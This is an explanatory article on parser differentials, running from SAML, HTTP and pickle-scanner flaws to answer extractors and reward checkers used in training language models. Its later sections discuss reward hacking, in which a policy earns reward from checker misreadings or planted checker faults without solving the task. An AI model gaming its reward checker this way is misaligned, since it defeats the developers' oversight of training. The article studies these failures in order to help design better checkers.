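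A flaw similar to the one behind the null-byte certificate appeared in August 2026. authentik's *Account Takeover via SAML NameID Comment Truncation* describes the flaw in authentik, an open-source login system. Under some non-default settings, the software read a user's name only up to an XML comment inside it, although the signature on the whole document remained valid. An attacker who could choose a name at the identity provider could put a victim's email address before the comment and take over the victim's account. The public vulnerability record, MITRE's *authentik* (2026), classifies the flaw as an "Interpretation Conflict".

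### Can anyone prove that two parsers agree?

Whether an algorithm can always determine if two parsers accept the same inputs depends on the kind of grammar they implement. For regular languages, an algorithm can always decide whether two grammars generate the same set of strings. This is also decidable for deterministic context-free languages, which a stack machine can recognise without guessing, though Ali and Smith note that the problem was apparently not settled until 1997. For context-free grammars in general, no algorithm can give the right result for every pair.

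The standard proof uses the halting problem. Let T be any program with a fixed input. If T stops, one string can record its complete run, step by step. Let G be a grammar that generates every string except a correct record of T stopping. G can be context-free because a stack machine can guess where a string contains a mistake and use its stack to compare the two neighbouring steps. Every second step in the record is written backwards, since a stack returns things in reverse order. Let H be a grammar that generates all strings.

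If T never stops, no correct record exists, so G leaves nothing out and L(G) = L(H). If T does stop, its record is missing from L(G), and the languages differ. An algorithm that could always decide whether two context-free grammars are equivalent could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

Sassaman and colleagues therefore have a second reason to want simple message formats without length fields. If the formats are deterministic context-free, an algorithm can check whether two grammars describe the same language. But no algorithm can always decide whether one deterministic context-free language is contained in another, so a developer can't always confirm that everything a filter accepts is valid for the program behind it.

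The theorem rules out a method that works for every pair of grammars, but someone may still be able to prove that a particular pair is equivalent. It also concerns only which strings the grammars accept, and two parsers can accept exactly the same strings but interpret them differently. For example, two calculators might both accept `1 + 2 * 3`, but one adds first and gets 9, while the other multiplies first and gets 7.

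To rule out that kind of differential, two grammars must also give each string the same parse tree, the structure that shows which parts belong together. Ali and Smith cite a surprising older result that this stronger equivalence is decidable for all context-free grammars. The method puts a pair of brackets around whatever each rule produces. This records the tree in the string, so the calculators' expressions become something like `[[1 + 2] * 3]` and `[1 + [2 * 3]]`, which are different strings. Bracketed grammars are always deterministic, so an algorithm can compare them.

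Most software, however, has no grammar to feed into this method. Ali and Smith found that programs often scatter their parsing code among the code that uses the data, and one program they examined parsed its input by using the command-line tool grep to search for a keyword. Whether two arbitrary programs behave identically is also undecidable. Tests can't prove that they do, because they cover only a finite number of the unlimited possible inputs.

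### Giving many parsers the same input

Researchers look for differentials by giving the same input to several parsers and comparing the results, a method called differential testing. Its main advantage is that nobody has to know the correct reading in advance. If two parsers disagree, a person can examine that input. The method misses any mistake that all the parsers share.

For The HTTP Garden, Kallus and colleagues collected 32 origin servers and 19 intermediaries, including commercial cloud services. They configured each origin server to return its interpretation of a request's address, headers, body and protocol version in a common format. A fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of unusual inputs, then altered a small starting set of requests over many generations. For some servers it also recorded which parts of the code each request reached, and it kept altering the requests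 that produced new behaviour.

Most disagreements between web servers are harmless, so the fuzzer applied two filters. A discrepancy had to be "meaningful", which excluded differences that the standard permits. It also had to be "durable", meaning that it survived at least one intermediary, since many clean up requests before forwarding them. The fuzzer grouped the remaining inputs by which pairs of servers disagreed, because inputs with the same pattern probably exposed the same bug. The researchers then checked by hand which discrepancies an attacker could use. They found 122 distinct discrepancies and judged 39 of the bugs exploitable. Developers had fixed 68 by the time of publication.

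Differential testing also works for formats that have no specification. *PICKLEFUZZER* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) tested pickle, Python's format for saving objects, which many people use to share machine-learning models. A pickle file can run code when loaded, so model-hosting sites scan files for malicious instructions. Python comes with three pickle parsers, and scanners tend to rely on a different one from the one that loads the file. Applegate and Kellas wrote a grammar based on the parsers' code, used it to generate files, and compared the errors and memory contents that each parser produced. They found 14 discrepancies, four of which could let a malicious file get past a scanner. They do not expect a fuzzer to prove that no others remain.

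Real traffic can also serve as test input. Before adopting ruby-saml, GitHub ran it alongside its own older code on live logins, of which GitHub handles about a million each business day. GitHub always used the older code's result, and engineers studied the cases where the two differed. About 3% of the mismatches came from settings where a field held an empty string instead of no value. The comparison also showed that the older code accepted documents with several statements about the user, whereas ruby-saml rejected them. Testing on live traffic is good for finding differences that would affect customers, but that traffic rarely contains the crafted documents an attacker would send. GitHub found the two-parser flaw through separate security reviews, in which people read the code.

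AI models now help with this work. In August 2026, Cyber Security News' *Claude AI Finds SAML Security Flaws* reported that a researcher at Oblique Security had used Claude Opus to look for unusual parser behaviour and turn it into working attacks. The researcher found complete login bypasses in four pieces of software this way, and the authentik flaw was one of them.

### Every repair is another possible reading

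Strict parsers that follow the same grammar all reject an invalid string, so they can't disagree about what it means. Lenient parsers may each repair the string differently. Five lenient parsers form ten pairs, and an attacker needs only one pair that disagrees and is used together in a real system. Sassaman and colleagues object to Postel's principle because it makes parsers behave less consistently.

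Ali and Smith found that the usual textbook picture of a differential, in which two parsers read a valid string differently, is inadequate because in many real cases the crafted input is invalid and both parsers should have rejected it. In the videoconferencing program Zoom, for example, a chat message could contain an invalid byte sequence that one parser read as one character and another read as three. The recipient's program could then find two messages where Zoom's server had found one. In Apple's iOS, several parsers accepted the malformed XML comment `<!--->`. One parser read it as the start of a comment and another read it as a complete comment, so they disagreed about whether the text that followed was part of the comment. This was useful to attackers because iOS records apps' permissions in XML.

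The HTTP/1.1 standard allows many such disagreements. Kallus and colleagues note that only senders have to obey its formal grammar. With a few exceptions, a receiver may interpret a malformed message however its developers like. The researchers suggest publishing a second grammar for receivers if receivers are meant to accept more than senders may produce. Receivers would then all be lenient in the same way, as already happens with malformed web pages. This is close to being "definite" in the sense of the 2012 patch to Postel's principle.

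Rejecting bad input helps only if the rest of the system responds properly to the rejection. Applegate and Kellas describe malicious pickle files that cause an error in a scanner but still load normally. The scanner raises no alert, and the user loads the file. Ruby-saml had a similar weakness. Nokogiri recorded errors in malformed documents but kept parsing, and ruby-saml used the result. GitHub found that checking for these errors would have blocked at least one of the working attacks, although the underlying differential would have remained.

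### When strict parsers disagree

Two parsers can both follow a specification exactly and still read the same input differently. JSON, a common format for exchanging data, stores values under names, and a document might contain `{"pay": 10, "pay": 1000}`. Under the JSON standard, names within an object should be unique but don't have to be, and parsers must accept every valid document. The standard doesn't specify which value to keep, so one parser can keep the 10 and another the 1000 without either repairing the input or breaking a rule. Rejecting duplicate names solves the problem only if every parser in the system does it.

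The ZIP format has the same gap, since it allows an archive to contain two files with the same name. Android apps are ZIP archives, and for a time Android could verify the signature on one copy of a file and install the other. The people who designed Android's parsers had assumed that file names would be unique.

Sometimes each specification is clear, but several apply to the same input. Ali and Smith found that developers disagree about whether the part of an email address after the @ may contain an underscore, because email, domain names and host names have separate rules. Underscores are allowed in domain names but not in host names. Two careful developers can therefore read the same documents and write parsers that accept different addresses.

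One of the two readers may also be a person. Ali and Smith describe a malicious PDF from 2022 that hid a second document named "has been verified. However PDF, Jpeg, xlsx". The PDF viewer included this name in the warning it displayed before opening the attachment. The software processed the words as a file name, but a hurried user could easily read them as the program's assurance that the file was safe.

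## Does the security argument apply to reward checkers?

In the security cases, one program inspects a message and another acts on it, and the two may interpret it differently. A reward checker usually has no second program, but its interpretation of a response can still differ from the designer's. The checker rewards a somewhat different set of responses from the one the designer intended, and the training algorithm receives only the checker's rewards.

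Sassaman and colleagues wrote about network software, so applying their argument to training extends their work. Verma comes closest to making the same case for reward checkers, telling developers to "refuse to guess" when a box is missing or malformed because, if the checker guesses, a policy can game it with text that merely looks like an answer. That advice comes from debugging training runs and doesn't draw on Postel or parser differentials.

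*Postel's Law for AI-Written Documents* (2026), a developer's blog post, argues for tolerant parsing in the developer's console, which displays a daily plan written by an AI assistant. It says the console should keep the content visible when the assistant changes a heading. Tolerance seems right there because a bad guess may put a button in the wrong place, but it doesn't reward the assistant for changing the heading.

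### Two sets of responses

For a given problem, let A be the set of responses the designer would accept and C the set the checker rewards. The false positives are the responses in C but not in A, written C \ A, and the false negatives are A \ C. Suppose the stallholder earns 18 dollars a day and the checker takes the last number in the text:

| Response | In A? | In C? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
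| "She earns 18 dollars a day." | Yes | Yes | Correct reward |
| "She earns 18 dollars a day, or 126 a week." | Yes | No | False negative |
| "She earns 20 dollars a day, after paying 18 for the stall." | No | Yes | False positive |
| "She earns 20 dollars a day." | No | No | Correct zero |

A lenient rule can therefore make both kinds of error. The trade-off is cleaner when a designer keeps a strict rule and adds a fallback for responses that the strict rule can't read. Call the rewarded set C₀ before the change and C₁ after it. Every response that earned a 1 still earns it, so C₀ ⊆ C₁, and therefore

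A \ C₁ ⊆ A \ C₀ and C₀ \ A ⊆ C₁ \ A.

The fallback can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it can remove false negatives and add false positives, but not the reverse. If the strict rule requires one box and the fallback takes the last number, the fallback correctly rewards the first response in the table and wrongly rewards the third.

These sets are the same whatever the policy writes, but the error rates depend on how often the policy writes each response. A fallback that causes few errors on the policy's current responses may cause many later in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without gold answers that rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. They hypothesize a similar decline in checkers that have gold answers.

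### Selection without an attacker

An attacker deliberately searches for messages that a parser will misread, whereas training can lead a policy to produce them unintentionally. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used for DeepSeek-R1, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a policy writes eight responses and the checker rewards two correct ones and one wrong one, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The three rewarded responses each score about +1.29, and the other five each score about −0.77. The algorithm therefore reinforces the wrong response as strongly as each correct one. If one of the other five was a correct answer without a box, the algorithm makes that answer less likely.

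Sassaman and colleagues' point about clear meaning also applies to reward checkers. Dropping the word "dollars" from "18 dollars" is safe if the problem asks for dollars. If it asks for cents and the gold answer is 18, the same repair rewards an answer that is wrong by a factor of 100. The repair of SEN became unsafe on a network when designers added the command SEEN. In training, new kinds of response appear without anyone planning them, so a repair can become unsafe even while its code and the prompt stay the same.

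Sassaman and colleagues also observe that programmers often assume each layer of software passes only well-formed data to the next. A checker has a similar weak point between extraction and comparison. The comparison step treats whatever string it receives as the policy's answer, so even an excellent symbolic comparison can't detect that the extractor picked up an intermediate result. Sassaman and colleagues warn against trusting data because of where it came from, which is worth remembering when the sender is the developer's own model.

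A guessed repair is also hard to audit. If a checker has a declared grammar, a reviewer can show that the code accepts a string the grammar excludes, which is a bug the developer can fix. A last-number fallback has no such rule to establish whether reading 126 was a mistake. Xin found that different checkers accepted from 0% to 75.1% of boxed answers, and from 0% to 100% of answers in scientific notation. Each checker behaved as designed, so Xin doesn't call these differences defects, but nobody had documented them. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of cases.

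Differences like these become ordinary parser differentials when developers train with one checker and evaluate with another. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), an open project, applied reinforcement learning to base models, which have had only their initial training on text. Its training checker took the text between two answer tags and required an exact match with the gold answer, while its evaluation used Math-Verify. If the exact match was literal, an answer of 0.5 would have failed in training and passed in evaluation when the gold answer was 1/2.

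### Errors that strict parsing leaves in place

Strictness makes C definite, but it doesn't make C equal to A. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) includes an artificial task in which the two differ. The model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, which gives a 12-digit answer made of 1s and 2s. Under the strict parsing rules, a response is valid only if it has exactly one "Final answer:" field, on the last non-empty line, with 12 permitted digits. But the checker then compares only the last two digits with the correct ones.

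Each problem has 2¹² = 4,096 valid answers, and one is correct. The checker rewards 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them, so 1,023 are false positives. The checker reads the same 12 digits from the model's output as the designer would. The fault lies entirely in the equality test, so langsec-style parsing would not have found it. The researchers planted the fault to study reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward without doing the intended task.

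A designer may want to reward valid reasoning as well as a right answer. Gupta and Joshi note that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is then a false positive. The response is outside A even if the extractor reads the answer perfectly and the comparison is exact.

A grammar can be too loose as well. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, compared two format rules on a smaller model from the same family. The first rule required a tagged block of reasoning and put no limit on what followed. Responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat, and the developers found endless garbled text after the answers. The second rule also required a tagged answer, with nothing after it. This prevented the growth, and the developers adopted it for every stage of their training.

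The garbled text was probably never in A, but the first rule allowed it, so a strict recognizer for that rule would have accepted it without guessing. The flat reward suggests that the extra text didn't increase the reward by itself and spread because nothing discouraged it. *Ring-Zero* separately found that giving every token equal weight in the training loss lengthens responses, which may have contributed. This is good evidence that a loose format allows unplanned behaviour, but weaker evidence that the policy found a misreading that increased its reward.

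### One sender, and no error message

Thomson and Schinazi recommend strictness only where people can update the software that sends faulty messages. Training meets that condition unusually well because the policy is the only sender, the training algorithm updates it at every step, and no old policies have to keep working. There is also no competing, more tolerant checker that rewards the policy for malformed answers.

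The policy does already favor some answer formats when training starts, though. On multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, Lyu found that 26.6% of base models' readable answers were boxed, compared with 58.3% for the same models after reinforcement learning. Most of the base models' other answers followed ordinary phrases such as "the answer is". A strict checker that reads only boxes would therefore miss most of the readable answers to such questions at the start of training.

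A strict network receiver can send an error message that gives the reason for a rejection. A reward checker gives the policy only a zero, which is the same for a correct answer without a box as for a wrong answer inside one. Thomson and Schinazi quote a later version of the robustness principle, under which receivers should, when in doubt, "discard faulty input silently". A checker's zero is closer to that silent discard than to the explicit errors they recommend. The checker can record a reason for its developer, but the algorithm that updates the policy still uses only the number.

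A reward of zero is informative only if another response to the same problem scores higher. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, so a group whose rewards are all equal has no effect on the policy. Suppose a policy answers each problem correctly half the time and uses the required box 2% of the time, independently of whether the answer is right. Each response then has a 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 chance of earning a reward, and a group of eight has a 0.99⁸, or about 92%, chance of earning none. If the checker accepted every correct answer regardless of format, that chance would fall to 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%.

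Verma describes a run in which a 32-billion-parameter model was trained on hard competition problems, with eight attempts at each and a reward of 1 or 0. In about 70% of the steps, every attempt failed and the loss was exactly zero. The run appeared to have failed, and its developers had drafted the order to stop it before they noticed that the remaining steps had an average reward of 0.48. The attempts failed because the problems were hard, but a model that solved the problems and wrote its answers in the wrong notation could produce the same record.

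Attackers and policies also find a parser's weak points differently. An attacker can study the source code and construct one strange message, which may need to work only once. A policy has to sample a response that the parser misreads, usually repeatedly, before the behaviour spreads. Gupta and Joshi call such an error exploitable only when the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce the behaviour. An absurd false positive may therefore do no harm if the policy never writes it, while a security engineer would still have to fix the equivalent bug.

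### When a lenient reading is the better one

The strongest evidence for leniency early in training comes from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which trained base models with two reward functions. One rewarded correct answers without requiring a format, and the other gave −1 to any response that broke the required format. Under the second function, Llama-3.1-8B wrote longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start but lost accuracy later. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a rigid format penalises correct attempts while a weak model is still exploring.

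This was harsher than strict parsing alone. A strict checker can give an unreadable response 0, the same as a wrong answer. With a penalty of −1, a correct answer without a box scores lower than a boxed wrong answer, if the wrong answer gets the usual 0. The experiment is evidence against format penalties, but weaker evidence about the effects of giving unreadable answers 0.

A strict location rule worked better in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. Its checker gave 1 if the text between the answer tags exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for format. With a suitable prompt, the base model already used the tags often, and it quickly learned to use them more. The two projects differ in their models, prompts and rewards, but the arithmetic of groups may also help explain the different outcomes, because the policy can learn from a zero for bad format only if it already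 gets the format right some of the time.

Tolerating errors early in training also carries a risk. Thomson and Schinazi warn that tolerance is most likely to cause trouble in early deployments, because later software copies the quirks. A policy's early habits similarly shape the responses it samples later. However, the designer can tighten the checker and continue training. If the policy still occasionally writes the required format, its bad habits should be easier to remove than a bug in thousands of deployed servers.

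The case for leniency is stronger when the purpose is to compare models. Lyu twice scored the outputs of four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each consisting of a base model and a version trained from it. With extractors copied from public code, reinforcement learning appeared to raise scores on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics by an average of 22.5 percentage points. With an extractor that also read answers stated in ordinary text, the gain was 4.0 points. Answer format therefore accounted for 82% of the reported gain, and still accounted for 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer. A 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe showed almost no such effect.

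Other evaluators publish both strict and lenient scores. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* explains that its benchmark's strict parser counts a correct measurement as a miss if it is outside the answer tags, which combines failures to measure with failures to follow the format. A language model therefore rereads every response, and the project reports a second set of scores. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also reports both scores for arithmetic problems. The models in that study were trained on random rewards, so training could not have taught them to exploit the lenient extractor, even though it falls back on the last number in the text.

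Lyu's extractor reads an answer only where the response states one explicitly, whether in a box, alone on a line, or after a phrase such as "the answer is". Otherwise it returns no answer, and it applies the same rules to both models. Thomson and Schinazi accept variation that a specification provides for in advance, and by that standard the different forms Lyu's extractor accepts are just part of a wide grammar. A designer could use a similar extractor as a reward checker without relying on guesses about what the model meant.

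The case for widening the grammar, or for adding a fallback that guesses the answer when parsing fails, depends on the responses that are in C₁ but not in C₀. If these are mostly correct, and remain so as the policy changes, rejecting them discards useful training signal and provides little protection. If the policy starts writing more of the incorrect ones, a fallback that looked accurate before training can start rewarding wrong answers. Both outcomes are possible, and only measurements of real checkers and training runs can establish how common each one is.

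## How do math answer extractors misread responses?

Most math answer extractors use a fallback chain, which tries several rules in a fixed order and keeps the first result found. Developers add rules so that the checker misses fewer correct answers, but a longer chain can also lose answers that a simpler rule would have found. Errors also occur after extraction, when the checker parses the answer or compares it with the gold answer.

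### A fallback chain, step by step

*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) uses a typical chain for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose reference solutions put the final number after the characters "####". In outline, it works like this:

```
if the response contains "#### N":         return N
else if it contains "\boxed{N}":           return N
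else if it contains "the answer is N":     return N
else if it contains a standalone number:   return the last one
else:                                      return nothing
```

A model rarely writes "####" by accident, so the first line is fairly safe. Each later line can read more responses, but on weaker evidence that the number is the final answer. Suppose again that the stallholder earns 18 dollars a day:

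| Rule | Response it adds | Correct response it misreads |
|---|---|---|
| "#### N" | "#### 18" | "#### 20. I forgot the stall fee, so it is 18." (returns 20) |
| Box | "\boxed{18} dollars a day" | "\boxed{126} a week, which is 18 a day" (returns 126) |
| "the answer is N" | "So the answer is 18." | "The answer is 3 times her morning earnings, or 18." (returns 3) |
| Last number | "She earns 18 dollars a day." | "She earns 18 dollars on each of the 7 days." (returns 7) |

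The last-number rule would have returned 18 for the first three misread responses, but the chain never reaches it because an earlier rule finds a number first.

Other fallback chains look for a boxed answer first, as *Pause and Reflect* (2026) does, or add steps in the middle. Laddha and colleagues look for whole numbers with commas before falling back on the last number. If a response ends "the hall printed 12,000 tickets and had 35 left", that extra step returns 12,000, even when the question asks how many were left.

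A chain also needs a rule for choosing among several matches of the same kind. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) takes the last box because the model may have revised its answer. Lyu found that two public extractors take the first "####" number instead. Laddha and colleagues collect all the "####" numbers and return the most common value, which helps with models that repeat themselves. If a model writes "#### 20" twice and then corrects it to "#### 18", taking the first number and taking the most common one both return 20.

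Taking the last box fails when that box doesn't contain the answer. HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, the documentation for an answer extractor, gives an example in which the problem uses a box around a number to mean how many divisors the number has. The solution's working therefore ends with `\boxed{12}=6`, followed by a note that the answer is 6 and is left unboxed to avoid confusion. A last-box rule returns 12, while HKUST-NLP's extractor returns 6, which it finds next to the word "answer".

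Some extractors save time by searching only the end of a response. XTuner, a library for training language models, has a reward function for GSM8K that reads only the last 300 characters. A comment in the code calls this a safe approximation for 300 tokens, but 300 characters of ordinary English are closer to 75 tokens. If a model gives its marked answer and then writes a paragraph checking it, the marker may fall outside the window. The function's strict mode would then find nothing, and its flexible mode would return the last number in that paragraph.

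Answers are harder to extract in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) because its model solves several problems in one response. As a last resort, its training code collects every boxed expression and assigns them to the problems in order. If the model also boxed an intermediate result in the first problem, every later answer would shift by one place.

The same paper reports that its chain recovers an answer from 99.2% of responses. In *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, extraction fails on fewer than 0.1% of GSM8K responses. These figures count how often the extractor returned something, which may not be the model's answer. Lyu found that one last-number rule occasionally returns a run of punctuation, such as an ellipsis, when a response contains no digits.

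Chains don't always misread responses in practice. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) used Math-Verify, whose chain can pick up expressions with no marker nearby. The paper acknowledges this risk but reports that manual inspection of the items found no such errors. Its own extractor for multiple-choice questions is stricter about weak evidence, accepting a letter in braces or between asterisks only if the response contains exactly one match.

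### Three rules, one set of responses

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) measures how much the extraction rule matters by generating responses once and scoring the saved text three times. The responses came from Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set, with a limit of 512 tokens each.

| Rule | Correct answers counted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number after "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% |
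| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equation, then the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The loose rule in the bottom row counted 472 fewer correct answers than the rule above it, even though it ends with the same last-number fallback. The patterns it tries first must have caused the loss, and Verma found that they matched intermediate arithmetic in some responses. A bad match stops the search, so a new pattern can lose correct answers this way if it is placed ahead of an existing rule, but not if it is added at the end as a fallback.

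The strict marker rule also lost correct answers, though far fewer. Verma's inspection found responses that continued after the marker or gave the final value later. Responses cut off by the length limit may also have contributed, since a response that stops in mid-calculation usually has a last number but no marker. In a separate run with the same model, problems and limit, 3.0% of responses reached the limit.

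The last-number rule has the highest count of the three, but that doesn't show it is the best. All three counts are matches with the gold answer, so some of the 1,192 may be responses whose last number happened to equal it. Verma doesn't say which rule is right, and the ranking could change with a model that often adds remarks after its answer.

Lyu's results suggest that last-number rules can do worse elsewhere. Lyu compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The improvements measured with two public last-number rules were 23.5% and 26.8% smaller than the improvement measured with Lyu's own extractor on the same responses. A rule would shrink the measured improvement if it missed correct answers from the trained models or accepted wrong answers from the untrained ones.

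Checkers that do the opposite and take the first number are much easier to fool. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote 120 wrong responses to simple arithmetic problems, and a checker of this kind accepted 100 of them. Requiring a final-answer marker reduced that number to 28, and tightening the numeric tolerance as well reduced it to zero. Ray designed the responses to expose these faults, so the result doesn't estimate how often a real model would benefit from them.

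### The leaderboard re-scoring of February 2025

In early 2025, Hugging Face carried out the largest public comparison of two extractors when it switched its ranking of open models to a new evaluator, Math-Verify. It re-scored all 3,751 models on 1,324 difficult competition problems. Math-Verify marked 61 more problems correct for the average model, a rise of 4.66 percentage points. DeepSeek models almost tripled their scores, mainly because they put answers in boxes that the old evaluator couldn't parse, and Qwen models more than doubled theirs. The order of the top 20 changed completely.

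Hugging Face sorted the old evaluator's failures by the step at which they occurred:

| Step | What the evaluator received | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "So it's \frac{1}{9}" | It found no answer, because the fixed closing sentence was missing |
| Parsing | 100%, a matrix, or a union of two intervals | It found the answer but couldn't convert it |
| Comparison | k = 1, with a gold answer of 1 | It treated the two as different |

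The largest gains were in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93). Hugging Face attributes them to answers written as sets and matrices, which suggests that parsing and comparison mattered there as well as extraction. Hugging Face doesn't report how much of the 4.66 points came from each of the three steps.

A re-scoring like this also can't show how many of the newly accepted answers were wrong. Ray tested Math-Verify on 100 constructed responses, 40 correct and 60 wrong. It accepted all 40 correct responses and 10 of the wrong ones. In those 10, the gold answer appeared somewhere in the prose but wasn't marked as final. A stricter checker, built on the symbolic mathematics library SymPy, could parse only 76 of the responses, compared with Math-Verify's 90, but it still accepted all 40 correct responses and none of the wrong ones.

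Hugging Face lists "So it's \frac{1}{9}" as an answer that the old evaluator should have read. Under Ray's rules, an unmarked value like this gets no reward. The two tests have partly different standards for which responses deserve a reward, so the same behaviour can be a repair under one and a false positive under the other.

### Twenty points between two scorers

In May 2026, *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* reported a gap of about 20 points between two scorers applied to the same responses. Two Qwen3 models had each produced eight responses to each of 500 competition problems. Both scorers could extract boxed answers. One compared strings after some normalising, and the other was Math-Verify.

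| Model | Problems | String comparison | Math-Verify | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 78.15% | 96.35% | 18.20 |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 71.73% | 94.53% | 22.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 73.33% | 75.83% | 2.50 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 76.67% | 80.00% | 3.33 |

The post attributes the gap to equivalent answers in different notation. String comparison rejected 2√2 when the gold answer was √8, and x² − 2x + 1 when it was (x − 1)². This explanation fits the small gaps on AIME, an American competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and so can be written in few ways. But Math-Verify also has its own extraction rules, so switching scorers changed both extraction and comparison, and a little of the 20 points may come from extraction.

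Symbolic comparison can accept wrong answers when a problem asks for an expression to be rewritten. A model asked to factor x² − 2x + 1 could copy the expression from the question and be marked correct, because it equals (x − 1)². Math-Verify's developers had a similar worry about inequalities.

Math-Verify was the most lenient of the scorers in the main comparison, but it rejected some correct responses that followed the prompt exactly. The prompt specified a last line of the form "Answer: X". After further training made the models more concise, many responses ended with this line and had no box. Math-Verify's pattern for plain text matches only numbers and arithmetic expressions, so it missed answers such as "Evelyn" or "north". A second pass put whatever followed "Answer:" into a box and ran Math-Verify again, which recovered 129 of 4,000 responses from the smaller model and 219 of 4,000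 from the larger.

The scorer that looked only for an "Answer:" line would have found "Evelyn". Comparing answers leniently doesn't help if the right answer is never found, so a checker's overall leniency is hard to express as one setting.

### Rewriting the gold answers

All these comparisons depend on the responses models wrote and on someone deciding which ones were correct. Xin avoided both problems by rewriting gold answers. According to earlier reports, one evaluator accepted only about 94% of its own gold answers because of problems parsing LaTeX. Xin wanted to know which kinds of answer it rejected.

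The audit began with 4,990 gold answers. About 3,000 came from public collections of mathematics problems, and Xin generated the other 2,000 because the collections had too few sets and intervals to test. A program then rewrote the answers using 43 rules. Some rules preserved the meaning, such as changing `\frac` to `\dfrac`, which prints a larger fraction. Others changed the meaning, such as adding one to the answer. For the rest, such as adding a unit or a box, the right verdict depended on the checker, so Xin reported those results separately and didn't count them as errors.

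Four checkers produced 307,420 verdicts in all. The table covers only the rewrites that preserved the meaning. Its last column, calculated from Xin's counts, includes notations that a checker doesn't claim to handle.

| Checker | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict | Accepted, all notations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% | about 87% |
| Three-step reference checker | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% | 87.3% |
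| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% | about 42% |

Each checker was scored only on the notations it is supposed to handle, so the range from 53.8% to 95.2% isn't quite a spread on identical inputs, as Xin describes it. The string normaliser does best partly because its score leaves out sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejected. Over all 31,266 rewrites, it is level with the reference checker. Without the generated answers, the reported figures put the reference checker slightly ahead (88.3% to 87.8%), although Xin writes that the order of the four checkers stays the same.

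Math-Verify's default and plain settings were the two configurations that disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. About a quarter of the rewrites used notations outside the plain setting's declared scope, which makes the large disagreement less surprising. Xin's counts imply that the default setting alone accepted about 44% of the rewrites and the plain setting alone accepted about 6%, so the plain setting is not just a stricter version of the default. Readers can't reproduce a paper's score if it reports using Math-Verify without naming the setting.

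Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the default setting's failures. It accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction with a full stop or a line break after it. Half of all the rewrites were of this kind, which inflates the percentage. Even so, the default setting rejected 37.2% of these rewrites and only about 3% of the others. Difficult LaTeX was a minor problem by comparison. Removing a trailing full stop before parsing is much easier than writing a better LaTeX parser.

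It is not known how many points a real model loses this way. Xin notes that models don't produce the rewrites at equal rates, and a full stop is common at the end of a sentence but unusual inside a box. The results also come from one version of the library, 0.9.0, which PyPI's *recent updates for math-verify* dates to January 2026.

### A tolerance that grows with the answer

Xin's reference checker compares strings first, then numbers, and then symbolic expressions. The numeric step is there to accept rounded decimals. It treats an answer a as equal to a gold answer g if

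|a − g| ≤ 10⁻⁴ × |g|.

The permitted error is therefore one ten-thousandth of the gold answer. For a gold answer of 500 it is 0.05, and for 9,000 it is 0.9, so no wrong whole number can pass in either case. At 10,000 the permitted error reaches 1, and the checker accepts 10,001. At 250,000 it reaches 25, so 50 wrong whole numbers pass.

Xin's results match this arithmetic exactly. Of 1,287 answers that were wrong by one, the checker rejected all 1,081 with gold answers below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with gold answers of 10,000 or more. The overall false positive rate of 16.0% mostly reflects the share of large answers in the sample. A test on AIME problems would have found no errors of this kind, because no AIME answer is above 999.

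The same tolerance can be too strict for small numbers. If the gold answer is 1/3, the checker accepts 0.33333 but rejects 0.333, which is off by one part in a thousand. Laddha and colleagues use a smaller tolerance of one part in a billion. An error of one then passes only when the gold answer is around a billion or more, but even 0.333333 is rejected for 1/3.

A relative tolerance behaves the same way at every size, which Laddha and colleagues present as an advantage. This works for measurements, where 10,001 metres is an excellent estimate of 10,000. But if a question asks how many ways there are to seat the guests and the correct answer is 10,000, then 10,001 is wrong. A checker can't determine the kind of question from the numbers alone, though the problem's author could record it with the gold answer.

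### Rejections and missing verdicts

The reference checker never rejected a correct rewrite, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them because its parser crashed. The parser crashed on every set and every unreduced fraction. The string normaliser always returned a verdict, but some were wrong. Both failures may give the policy the same zero reward, but the developer has to tell them apart because the reference checker needs a better parser and the normaliser needs a better equality test.

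Xin therefore reports coverage, the share of inputs on which a checker returned any verdict, alongside the error rates. Ray found a case outside mathematics where coverage mattered. A widely used validator for tool calls, the structured requests that a model sends to other software, failed to parse any of 80 faulty calls, so it accepted none of them and its result looked perfect.

Coverage can mislead in the other direction. The reference checker accepted every correct rewrite that it judged, but so would a program that accepted everything. The checker's weakness with large numbers appeared only when Xin gave it wrong answers.

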